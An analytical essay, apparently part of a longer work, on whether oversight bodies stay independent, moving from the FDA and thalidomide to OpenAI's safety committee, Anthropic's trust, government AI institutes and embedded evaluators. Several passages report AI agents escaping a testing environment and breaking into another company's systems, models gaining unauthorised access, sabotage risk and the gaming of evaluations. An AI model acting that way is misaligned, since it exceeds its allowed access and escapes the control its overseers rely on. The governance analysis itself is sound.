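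The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did face such an industry in September 1960, when the Merrell company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Under the law at the time, the company could start selling after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, a new reviewer, kept ruling that the application was incomplete. Merrell contacted the agency about 50 times and complained to her superiors, who supported her. In late 1961 doctors linked the drug to severe birth defects, and Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide, but few in the United States, where patients had received it only as trial samples.

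In his 2010 history of the FDA, *Reputation and Power*, Daniel Carpenter argues that Kelsey was firm partly because she was applying demanding standards for reviewing drugs that the agency's scientists had developed during the 1950s. In his view, the FDA's reputation among doctors, scientists, politicians and the public gave it power over companies, and the wish to protect that reputation gave its officials a reason to be careful. Reputation could thus serve some of the same purpose as the reward in Laffont and Tirole's model. However, an agency with a reputation for caution may also make patients wait too long for a useful drug.

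### What inquiries can and cannot establish

Official inquiries can obtain evidence that economists and survey researchers rarely see. The House committee received about 600,000 pages of records, which is how a line in a 2013 email became public. Such records can show who knew about a danger, when they knew and sometimes why they kept quiet. They can also confirm that people gave a warning before the disaster, as the unions did about Boeing, rather than only claiming afterwards to have seen it coming.

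Most inquiries disband before anyone knows whether their remedies worked. The Columbia board is valuable partly because it could check what had happened to the Rogers Commission's advice after 17 years. A private commission on Fukushima also had a successor, which published *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (Asia Pacific Initiative, 2022).

Inquiries cannot show how often similar bodies resist adopting the views of those they oversee, because large public inquiries happen only after accidents. Suppose 80 of 100 guardian bodies depend on the industry for information, and ten of the 100 suffer a disaster. Even if dependence has no effect on the risk of disaster, inquiries should find it in about eight of the ten cases. A reader of those ten reports might easily conclude that dependence causes disasters.

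Judging whether dependence is dangerous requires knowing how many of the other 90 bodies depended on the industry for information. If only 27 did, then 8 of the 35 dependent bodies had a disaster (23%), compared with 2 of the 65 independent ones (3%), and dependence would look dangerous. The ten inquiries' findings would be the same whatever that number was. The Columbia board's comparison with Naval Reactors helps a little, but the board chose organisations it already knew to be successful and did not look for any that had independent safety staff and failed anyway.

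Hindsight adds to the problem. Staff and unions at many agencies complain about resources and pressure, but investigators read those complaints closely only at agencies where something went wrong. The benefits of caution are even harder to see. Kelsey became famous because thalidomide had caused visible harm in countries that sold it. If every country had refused the drug, she would be on record as a new reviewer who delayed a sedative for 18 months over missing paperwork.

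## Safety committees and trusts at AI companies

Governments created most of the bodies that those inquiries examined, but OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, have created their own guardian bodies. OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors who oversee how it develops and releases its models. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members come from outside the company and choose most of its directors. Both bodies are only a few years old, and outsiders know much more about their powers than about how they have used them.

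### Power over releases and power over directors

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that may weigh a public purpose alongside profit, under the control of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. It settled the committee's position in a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), who agreed in return not to object to the change:

- The committee belongs to the nonprofit's board, and its chair may not be a director of the commercial company. He may attend all the commercial board's meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.
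- The committee can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- On safety and security, the commercial directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not weigh the financial interests of stockholders.

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists almost identical conditions.

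Anthropic's trust has power over the company's directors but no direct power over its products. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares to the public, the trust holds a special class of stock that has no economic rights but lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors, in practice four out of seven. Trustees who objected to a release would have to persuade those directors to stop it, or replace them and hope that the new ones acted in time. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed for *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), had seen nothing explicit in the prospectus that left decisions about releases to the board. The trust's duty is also looser than the one at OpenAI, since the trust must see that Anthropic balances stockholders' interests against those of the public.

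On paper, then, OpenAI's committee is closer to the dangerous decisions and has a stricter duty when it makes them.

### What the two bodies have done

The best public evidence that the committee uses its powers comes from its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, who testified in a lawsuit brought against OpenAI by Elon Musk, an early funder. Kolter said the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, that its requests for more information had held up other releases, and that the company had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that regards the restructuring as a loss for the public, quotes this testimony and finds it encouraging, but complains that outsiders don't know when the delays happened or why.

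The more the delays hurt the company's business, the stronger the evidence would be that the committee is independent. On Peltzman's reasoning, even a friendly regulator would insist on a minor precaution such as a two-day wait for a test result. A two-month wait while a rival won customers would be much stronger evidence. The lack of pushback fits both cases, because a company has no reason to argue over a delay that does it no harm.

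In September 2026, OpenAI also publicly held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", in words quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. If the managers would have made that decision without the committee, it is evidence of their caution, not of the committee's influence.

The trust's main acts have been appointments. By October 2026 it had put three people on Anthropic's board: Reed Hastings, a founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft; and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. The trust's fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). With that seat filled, the trust's directors could outvote the others four to three. While it was empty, the board could split three to three,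 and the chief executive would normally break the tie. The trustees could restore their majority by filling the seat.

Power over appointments can also be weaker than it looks. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and he returned four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him left. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review traced the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than worries about safety. Even so, Anthropic's trustees would probably face similar resistance if they used the directors they had appointed to remove a popular founder.

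### Who chooses the members

The committee's members come from the nonprofit's board, and nearly all of that board's members also sit on the commercial board. In its September 2026 report, Not For Private Gain counted Kolter as the only exception. It also objected to the recent addition of David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards, because each runs a company that is a prominent OpenAI customer.

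The overlap weakens another protection in the memorandum. The commercial company must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, and if the two disagree, the nonprofit's board decides. But most of that board's members are also directors of the company whose refusal they would be reviewing. OpenAI has to train them every year in their duties to each board. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors in this position, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

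Delaware and California gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who served only the nonprofit. In September 2026 it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who attends the commercial board's meetings as a nonvoting observer. That appears to satisfy Delaware, which asked for two such directors. California's memorandum specifies a "current" director, which could mean that OpenAI should have moved somebody already on the board in 2025.

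Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. The design that Anthropic published in 2023 gave trustees one-year terms and let them elect their successors. In 2026 Anthropic described the selection as "in consultation with the company". That consultation could be a formality or close to a veto, depending on how the trustees treat the company's opinion. loops wanted Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement, which might restrict whom the trust can appoint as directors. Neither was public on 7 October 2026.

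A trustee with a one-year term has much less protection than the head of Naval Reactors, who serves a long term. At Anthropic, her fellow trustees decide whether she stays, which is better than leaving it to the company. But if she keeps raising unwelcome objections, she may annoy the other trustees as well as the managers, and the trustees could let her term run out without having to give a reason.

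### Money on both sides

Anthropic's trustees have little financial stake in the company's profits. They hold no equity and receive pay only for their time and service, so they do not gain when the share price rises. However, the prospectus gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust.

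OpenAI's committee is in a different position because the foundation it belongs to owns 26% of the company. *Not For Private Gain* values the stake at close to $200 billion. If a delayed release reduced the company's value by 1%, the foundation would lose about $2 billion on paper. A committee member who owns no shares might still think of the medical research that the money could have paid for.

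The rule that directors consider only the mission is meant to address this problem. It gives a director who wants to object a firm legal argument. It is less likely to help a director who has sincerely come to believe a model is safe, because being on guard against bias may not remove it, as with the auditors Moore and colleagues studied.

Not For Private Gain found no public sign that OpenAI's nonprofit employed anyone to help the safety committee, whose members are all part-time, although it had hired people to run its grants. If the committee relies on OpenAI's own safety staff instead, their budget and promotions will come from the managers the committee is supposed to check. NASA's safety office depended on the managers it oversaw in a similar way. The memorandum entitles the nonprofit to better support than this, and it could ask for dedicated staff now.

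### What the committee hears

OpenAI's oversight faced a serious test in 2026. On 21 July the company disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI staff had noticed some of the agents' unusual behaviour in May but did not understand what it meant. After the break-in, the company took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the incident.

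Not For Private Gain asks whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs. The answer matters, but a part-time director could hardly have recognised a danger that the engineers watching the system had missed. Directors can depend on engineers for information in this way even if nobody hides anything. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing its investigation of the incident.

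The same question applies to Anthropic, whose models have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The trust must receive notice before certain actions, such as, according to loops, the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. Advance notice is of little use for accidents, because nobody plans them. The trustees would have to hear about an accident from the company's leaders or from the directors the trustees had appointed.

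Managers may also mislead a reviewer. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in the Musk case about an older internal board that reviewed models before release. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports her testimony that Altman told her the company's lawyers had cleared a model to skip this review. She said she did not believe he was telling the truth. This is one witness's account of a different body, but OpenAI's present committee also could not act on a model that never reached it.

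### The dismissed researchers' letter

Employees can tell a guardian body what managers leave out, if they feel safe doing so. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. A week later they published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter addressed to the committee and two other OpenAI bodies.

Two of the three had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that OpenAI brought in. He says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. Mikita Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to preserve the ability to monitor advanced models. He says that board members and senior executives knew about this work, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.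 Jasmine Wang says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for accessing an executive's email. She says that the company had given her access for recruiting, that IT staff had failed to remove it when she asked, and that she reported opening a sensitive message within minutes.

OpenAI, however, said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information, and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. It also told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specific reasons. The three deny leaking a story about weaker monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model, and say nobody asked them about a rumour concerning a shared board memo.

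In their letter, they ask OpenAI to keep its promise to place outside safety auditors inside the company, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups.

An outsider cannot tell who is right about the dismissals. Companies have good reasons to protect confidential information, and a safety job does not exempt an employee from the rules. The effect on the committee depends on what the remaining staff believe happened. If they know that their colleagues broke a clear rule, they can avoid doing the same and still report hazards. If they are guessing, they are safest saying less, especially to outsiders and directors. In Laffont and Tirole's terms, the reward for reporting has fallen, even if OpenAI did not want to discourage anyone. The committee could raise that reward by finding out what happened and telling staff which conduct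 was acceptable.

### Helping the company and judging it

Members of both bodies advise the companies they oversee. The trustees advise Anthropic's leadership on important decisions. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, became a trustee in July 2026 and will also contribute to the company's economic research. Christiano wrote that he hoped to offer OpenAI expertise and assistance. Advising a company gives overseers information they would never get from a distance, but it also means they must judge plans they helped shape.

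Some members have business ties too. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, joined the trust in October 2026, less than three weeks after Harvard announced that he was stepping down as an AI adviser. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) reports that he had helped get the faculty access to several companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude. Like Vélez and Vince at OpenAI, he came from the customer's side. A customer may want its supplier to prosper, but it also suffers when the product fails. These ties are worth disclosing, but they are not evidence that anyone has made a wrong decision.

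#### Two careers

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, became a trustee of Anthropic's trust in January 2026. In August, after about seven months overseeing the company, he left to work for its managers as its first chief global affairs officer, reporting to its president, Daniela Amodei (Dastin, 2026, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*). Anthropic announced his resignation from the trust and his new job in the same statement, which did not mention a cooling-off period.

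This is a clear case of the revolving door, but it isn't evidence that Cuéllar did the company a favour. Showing that would require knowing when the company first raised the job, what he did as a trustee after that, and whether the other trustees acted differently. The move could still affect his successors, who now know that a trustee can become a senior executive and that only one company can make that offer. As with the patent examiners, a predictable employer may make leniency more tempting.

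Christiano has moved between guardian bodies. He led research at OpenAI on making AI systems follow human intentions, then left in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. In 2023 he was one of Anthropic's first trustees. He left that role in 2024 to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a new government body, and joined the OpenAI committee in September 2026.

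Christiano gives his reasons for joining in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). He estimates the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, and stresses that these figures are subjective. He thinks the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but that OpenAI could reduce it considerably if it rose to the occasion. He says his joining neither endorses nor criticises OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour they can verify.

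His appointment runs against the pattern in which a body replaces its most cautious members with milder ones. It also gives outsiders a baseline, so if his estimate fell sharply after two years on the committee, they could ask what evidence had changed it. The drop would not prove that he had absorbed the company's outlook, since better safety methods would also be a good reason to worry less.

Christiano is as exposed as Cuéllar in some respects. He used to work for the company he now oversees, and he probably knows many of its researchers. METR, which investigated OpenAI's incident, began as a team at the centre he founded. In a field this small, a rule against personal ties would exclude most of the people who understand the subject. His career prospects are less of a concern, because governments, charities and several companies value his reputation for independence, and he would damage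 it by being lenient with one of them.

### The trustees from 2023 to 2026

Only one of Anthropic's original trustees, the chair, was still a trustee three years later. The table combines Anthropic's 2023 announcement with the list in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). The rows do not show who replaced whom.

| 2023 | October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah, Clinton Health Access Initiative (chair) | Neil Buddy Shah (chair) |
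| Jason Matheny, RAND Corporation | Richard Fontaine, Center for a New American Security |
| Paul Christiano, Alignment Research Center | Ben Bernanke, former chair of the Federal Reserve |
| Kanika Bahl, Evidence Action | Christopher Stubbs, Harvard University |
| Zach Robinson, Effective Ventures US | Vacant since Cuéllar left in August |

The first group included a leading technical AI safety researcher and Robinson, who ran a charity from the effective altruism movement, which considers AI one of the gravest risks to humanity. Nobody in the second group has made a career in AI safety. Mowshowitz says the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The prospectus still describes the trustees as having expertise in AI safety, among other fields.

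In other ways the expertise has grown. Bernanke is an authority on financial crises and led the Fed through one, though he was also its chair when Buiter accused it of absorbing Wall Street's fears. Stubbs has run large scientific projects and advises the US government on defence technology. An AI company now affects jobs, national security and the way scientists work, so a panel of only safety researchers would also have gaps in its expertise.

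None of this shows whether the trust has become less cautious. A person's profession is a poor measure of her views on risk, and an economist who has watched banks collapse might be harder to reassure than an engineer. Detecting drift would require a record of individual trustees' opinions or votes, like the one for the Fed's interest-rate committee. The membership changes do resemble drift through turnover, since trustees left one at a time, Christiano for a public job, and the remaining trustees elected respected people to replace them. Nothing suggests that Anthropic drove out anyone for being too strict.

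The loss of technical knowledge is easier to establish, and it increases information dependence. When engineers tell the trustees that a test shows a model is safe, someone has to know what the test could have missed. Stubbs may be able to work that out, and the trust could hire advisers. Otherwise the trustees must rely on the people they are supposed to check.

### When a company loosens its own rules

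A guardian body matters most when the company wants to relax a promise. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally. The safety policy it was replacing let the board approve changes in consultation with the trust, so the trustees could advise on the decision but not block it. If the directors went ahead over their objections, the trustees' only remaining option was to replace directors.

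Whether the change was a sign of capture depends partly on whether it was a mistake. A company that pauses alone may hand the lead to less careful rivals, and a trustee could sincerely accept that argument. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as taking the same position, that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. But a company near the front of the race always had the most to lose by keeping a promise to pause, and Anthropic gave up its promise as its models became more powerful. It would help to know what the trustees advised, and whether they asked for anything in exchange for the lost commitment.

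OpenAI faces a similar complaint. In May 2026 it published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with Californian and European law. Not For Private Gain calls this a watered-down version of OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework because it omits some commitments, including a commitment to stop developing a model once it reaches a critical level of dangerous capability. The older framework is still in force, and OpenAI paused some work on Astra when the model came near that level in cybersecurity. But OpenAI had put off writing the safeguards for such models, and it was still promising to revise the framework even after judging that Astra might need them.

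OpenAI's committee has the right to approve the company's actions on safety and security, so it should have had more say in the new framework than the trust had at Anthropic. But OpenAI has not published the contract that defines those actions, so outsiders can't tell whether the framework needed the committee's approval or received it.

Neither body would therefore meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture at present. Each company has a written mission that can stand in for the public interest, and each has relaxed or narrowed some commitments, but there is no proof that the company's influence over the guardian body caused the change.

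### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind and Meta have relied on internal reviewers. In April 2025 Google DeepMind described two review groups, a safety council led by co-founder Shane Legg and another group co-chaired by its chief operating officer. Meta's framework for frontier AI, published in February 2025, left decisions about risky models to the company's own managers. Meta also funds an independent Oversight Board, but it was set up to rule on Facebook and Instagram posts and has no authority over the release of AI models.

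Internal reviewers depend on the company for their appointment, pay, information, colleagues and promotion. They may still be strict, as Naval Reactors has been, although unlike an AI company it has no product to sell. They also tend to know the models better than a trustee who visits a few times a year. But if they lose their caution, there is no outside member to notice.

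## AI regulators, government institutes and outside evaluators

If an AI company's own reviewers lose their caution, people outside the company have to notice. Legislators, regulators, and the government institutes and private groups that test AI models could do this, but they usually depend on the companies for information, and often for permission to examine a model at all. They also compete with the companies for the same few researchers.

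### Interviews about influence on AI policy

Experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues described many ways companies were trying to influence US AI policy. The researchers showed them a table of possible methods and asked which mattered most. Agenda-setting, or steering officials towards some problems and solutions and away from others, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Advocacy such as lobbying came up in 13, influence through academic research in 10, and companies' control over information in 9.

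A company can set the agenda by writing a voluntary safety policy before legislators write a law, so that the law starts from the company's version. Interviewees worried about this with Anthropic's 2023 safety policy and the commitments AI companies made to the White House that year. Companies can also keep a debate on technical details, where they have the best figures. A former congressional staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

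OpenAI's published guidance for third-party evaluators advises them to choose a testing setup that suits the task, because a standard one may understate what a model can do. An evaluator who adopts the guidance lets a company help define what counts as a good test of its products. The advice is sensible, though, and Wei and colleagues say that agenda-setting is not always harmful.

Cultural capture through status came up in seven interviews. One interviewee thought elected officials wanted to be close to "the cool tech CEO". Another said executives dismissed outside experts as outdated and claimed that engineers who really understood AI did not fear it. An official who can't check that claim has to decide whose expertise to trust, as bank regulators did with value-at-risk models. But nobody suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry the way Kwak described in finance.

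Interviews can uncover private dinners and meetings that leave no public record. But Wei and colleagues found some interviewees through referrals and did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Only two interviews were with current or former government staff, both from Congress, so the study mostly records what outside experts believed about officials. The table may also have prompted people to mention methods they would not otherwise have thought of. Fifteen mentions of agenda-setting show wide agreement that companies attempt it, but not that it changed a law, and in early 2024 there were hardly any laws on general-purpose AI to examine.

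### Counts from news articles

For *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues studied news articles instead of conducting interviews. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, drawn from earlier research and months of expert discussion, and found 249 instances of them in 100 articles. Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection that researchers had shared with one another. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three international AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act.

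Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first set of articles but only 3% of the Reuters reports, and the revolving door appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. These gaps are not surprising, because the first set came from a collection about regulation and capture, but they mean the total of 249 depends heavily on where the articles came from. The Reuters figures also don't show that lobbying is rare, since reporters hear about few private meetings and have little reason to write about the routine ones.

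The researchers also disagreed often about which mechanisms appeared in an article. Two people coded each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, had at least one in common for another 44, and had none in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion, which can correct oversights and misunderstandings, but another team using the same list might well arrive at different counts.

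Birhane and colleagues count a broad range of conduct as mechanisms of capture, including exaggerating what a technology can do and disregarding existing laws. But when a company breaks privacy law, its regulator may be independent and just not have caught it yet. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their study doesn't measure how much capture takes place or establish what causes it, but they conclude that policymakers should treat it as an emergency.

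The study is more useful for finding cases to investigate. It found ten instances of the revolving door, six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of them, the official held a stake in a company while in office. An investigator could compare the decisions each of these four officials made about that company with their decisions about its competitors.

### Government institutes and the EU AI Office

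The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which succeeded the US AI Safety Institute, test advanced models before release. They have relied largely on companies' voluntary cooperation. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* describes one consequence. OpenAI said it had fixed a weakness in GPT-5.5's safeguards and that outside testers it had engaged confirmed the fix. The UK institute could not properly test the final safeguards, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's account.

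A company in a hurry may fail to supply the right version of a model in time, even without bad faith. But an institute that depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to be polite, because if it embarrasses the company, it might get less time with the next model. The institute does have some bargaining power, because a company can tell customers that government experts have tested its product, and because governments know things about weapons and cyberattacks that companies don't.

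The European Commission's AI Office is in a stronger legal position. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers reduce the office's need for companies' goodwill, but its staff still have to understand what a company gives them and recognise what is missing.

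Companies had a chance to influence the rules before the office began enforcing them. An interviewee told Wei and colleagues that 77% of senior Commission officials' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. Birhane and colleagues cite critics who say that successive drafts of the code of practice for general-purpose AI became weaker until its protections for human rights were optional. The meetings and the weaker drafts are consistent with capture, but they don't show that the companies' arguments caused the changes.

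#### Pay and staff moves

Governments cannot match what AI companies pay. The top of the ordinary US federal pay scale is a little under $200,000 a year, and the UK institute advertised research posts in 2025 at up to about £145,000. Leading AI companies often pay experienced researchers several times as much when shares are included. Officials therefore know what a move would be worth, even if no company has offered them a job or hinted at one.

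People have moved in both directions between AI companies and government. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, left in early 2025 and joined Anthropic soon afterwards. Under her, the institute had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models. At the UK institute, the chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked on safety at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI. Rishi Sunak, who founded the institute as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025. Christiano was one of Anthropic's trustees before he joined the US institute, and he now sits on OpenAI's safety committee.

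Officials who wrote AI policy have also moved into industry. Wei and colleagues' interviewees mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister who helped found the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption in the EU's AI Act that would have benefited it. They also mentioned a senior aide to Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader of the US Senate, who joined Microsoft. One interviewee expected AI's revolving door to eventually resemble the defence industry's, because so much money could depend on how an agency interprets one line of a law. Others did not think the revolving door was a major issue yet.

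None of these moves shows that anyone did a favour in office. The studies of patent examiners and rating analysts suggest how to look for one. If a tester at an institute later joined a company whose models she had tested, her reports on those models could be compared with her colleagues' reports on the same models. Institutes would need to record who tested each model and what each tester concluded. With so few models and testers, it might take years to tell a favour from an ordinary difference of opinion.

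People who move into government institutes after building these models know where to look for problems, and the institutes would be much weaker without them. Their former colleagues may also tell them things informally. But if nearly everyone qualified to judge a model learned the subject at the same few companies, they may share assumptions that none of them thinks to question.

### Evaluators inside OpenAI

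Private evaluators used to test a model mostly in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a dangerous model might cause harm inside a company long before the public can use it. The Hugging Face break-in arose at that earlier stage. Safety also depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, which evaluators cannot test by questioning the model.

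Sam Altman promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. On 16 November the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the agreements are far more limited than what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

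Apollo Research may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, its staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Employees who have not been approved therefore cannot quietly report a problem to Apollo, and after the three dismissals, some may not want to try.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the approved list and can seek official statements about things they learn informally. The company has secrets worth protecting, and an outsider who could read every message would see much that had nothing to do with safety.

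#### What evaluators may publish

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo Research's terms, which show how information can fail to reach the public. Suppose an engineer tells an evaluator that a monitoring system was off for part of a training run. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

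Evaluators' right to describe the limits on what they can publish has some value, because readers would at least know that something was missing. They would not know whether it was a trade secret or a serious danger. In Laffont and Tirole's model, by contrast, Congress cannot tell an agency that found nothing from one that hid what it found.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the conditions of a six-week project to review the company's tests for deception and similar behaviour:

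- Transluce, a nonprofit, takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace.
- OpenAI reviews and approves the staff who will work there, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.
- Transluce can request more access, and will report publicly what OpenAI granted or refused.
- It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
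- OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee receives the full report without redactions.

The last condition could help the committee, whose part-time members otherwise learn about the models mostly from the people they oversee. The ban on publishing results about internal models is harder to reconcile with Apollo Research's argument that some of the worst risks arise before release. The public will have to rely on the committee to act on those results.

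Transluce takes no fee, so OpenAI cannot threaten to stop paying it, but OpenAI can still refuse further access. The two organisations plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. The pilot begins in early December, so Transluce may be finishing its report while it negotiates the next project. An evaluator whose staff, donors and reputation depend on access to AI companies could find that as uncomfortable as an auditor waiting to hear about next year's contract.

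The four evaluators also have different relationships with OpenAI. METR can set its own priorities within an agreed assessment of the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that Goodfire turned down an offer from OpenAI worth more than $5 billion. If true, this is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence, but few evaluators will ever get such a large offer.

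Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six of its staff would spend four months at OpenAI examining training, testing and internal use. By 4 December, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed the work so much that Apollo might not be able to reach a conclusion. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". An evaluator that had come to share the company's views would have had little reason to complain publicly during the project.

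### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has a longer record of publishing criticism of a company that gives it access. It relies on donations and has said it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though some have given it free access and computing credits. METR (2026) had access to the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4.6 model might sabotage people's work when it reviewed the report. It thought the report generally represented the evidence clearly, but in March it published its criticisms and an account of how it had carried out the review.

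METR (2026) was harsher in its next review, in May, writing that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of AI speeding up AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff. METR objected that the sample was small and the questions too coarse, and cited its earlier research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

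Anthropic nevertheless gave METR internal data for a further study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. In the report, published on 5 November, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the change to AI helping with the research. It also said that Anthropic had understated the acceleration in its August risk report.

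Some of these findings are better evidence of METR's independence than others. News that a company's models are improving twice as fast alarms many safety researchers, but it might please investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic had much less to gain from METR saying that the company's risk report had understated the problem. METR's criticism in May is also good evidence, because METR made it without knowing whether Anthropic would invite it back.

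Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That safety reason is plausible, but the redaction also suits Anthropic's commercial interests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February report had relied heavily on non-public evidence, and that METR's earlier work had not reviewed whether it was appropriate to leave that evidence out.

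An honest evaluator can also be misled. After an earlier review in 2025, METR warned that its methods would not work if a developer tried to game them. The FAA's engineers were in a similar position when Boeing's representatives kept quiet about MCAS. METR's record is therefore strong evidence that it does not soften its conclusions, but weaker evidence that they are right.

Five days after the November assessment, Anthropic said that it had met its own safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, so METR's report may not have been the reason. Outsiders could tell whether METR changed a decision or only described the situation to the public if they could see what Anthropic's managers had concluded before reading the report.

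### Who will hire the auditors in Illinois

These arrangements are voluntary, and a company can end them when they become inconvenient. But Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to do so.

Requiring an audit does not determine who controls the auditor. In ordinary company audits, the company chooses the firm and pays its fee. Unless Illinois officials take over those decisions, developers will choose and pay their own auditors, as the plants in Gujarat did. An auditor with no other tie to a developer may still want to keep the contract.

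The incentive could be stronger in AI because there are so few clients. An AI audit firm with four developers as clients, each paying the same fee, would lose a quarter of its income if one left after a critical report. An accounting firm with 1,000 equal clients would lose 0.1%. The AI audit firm would also know that its other three clients had probably heard why the first one left.

A shortage of auditors would reduce the pressure on them to be lenient. If only two or three organisations could do the work, a developer that dismissed one could not easily find a milder replacement, and might have to explain the change to the state. The shortage will probably ease as the law creates a market, and new firms may then compete on price and on being easy to work with. METR and Transluce would also have to decide whether to accept fees, which would change how independent they are.

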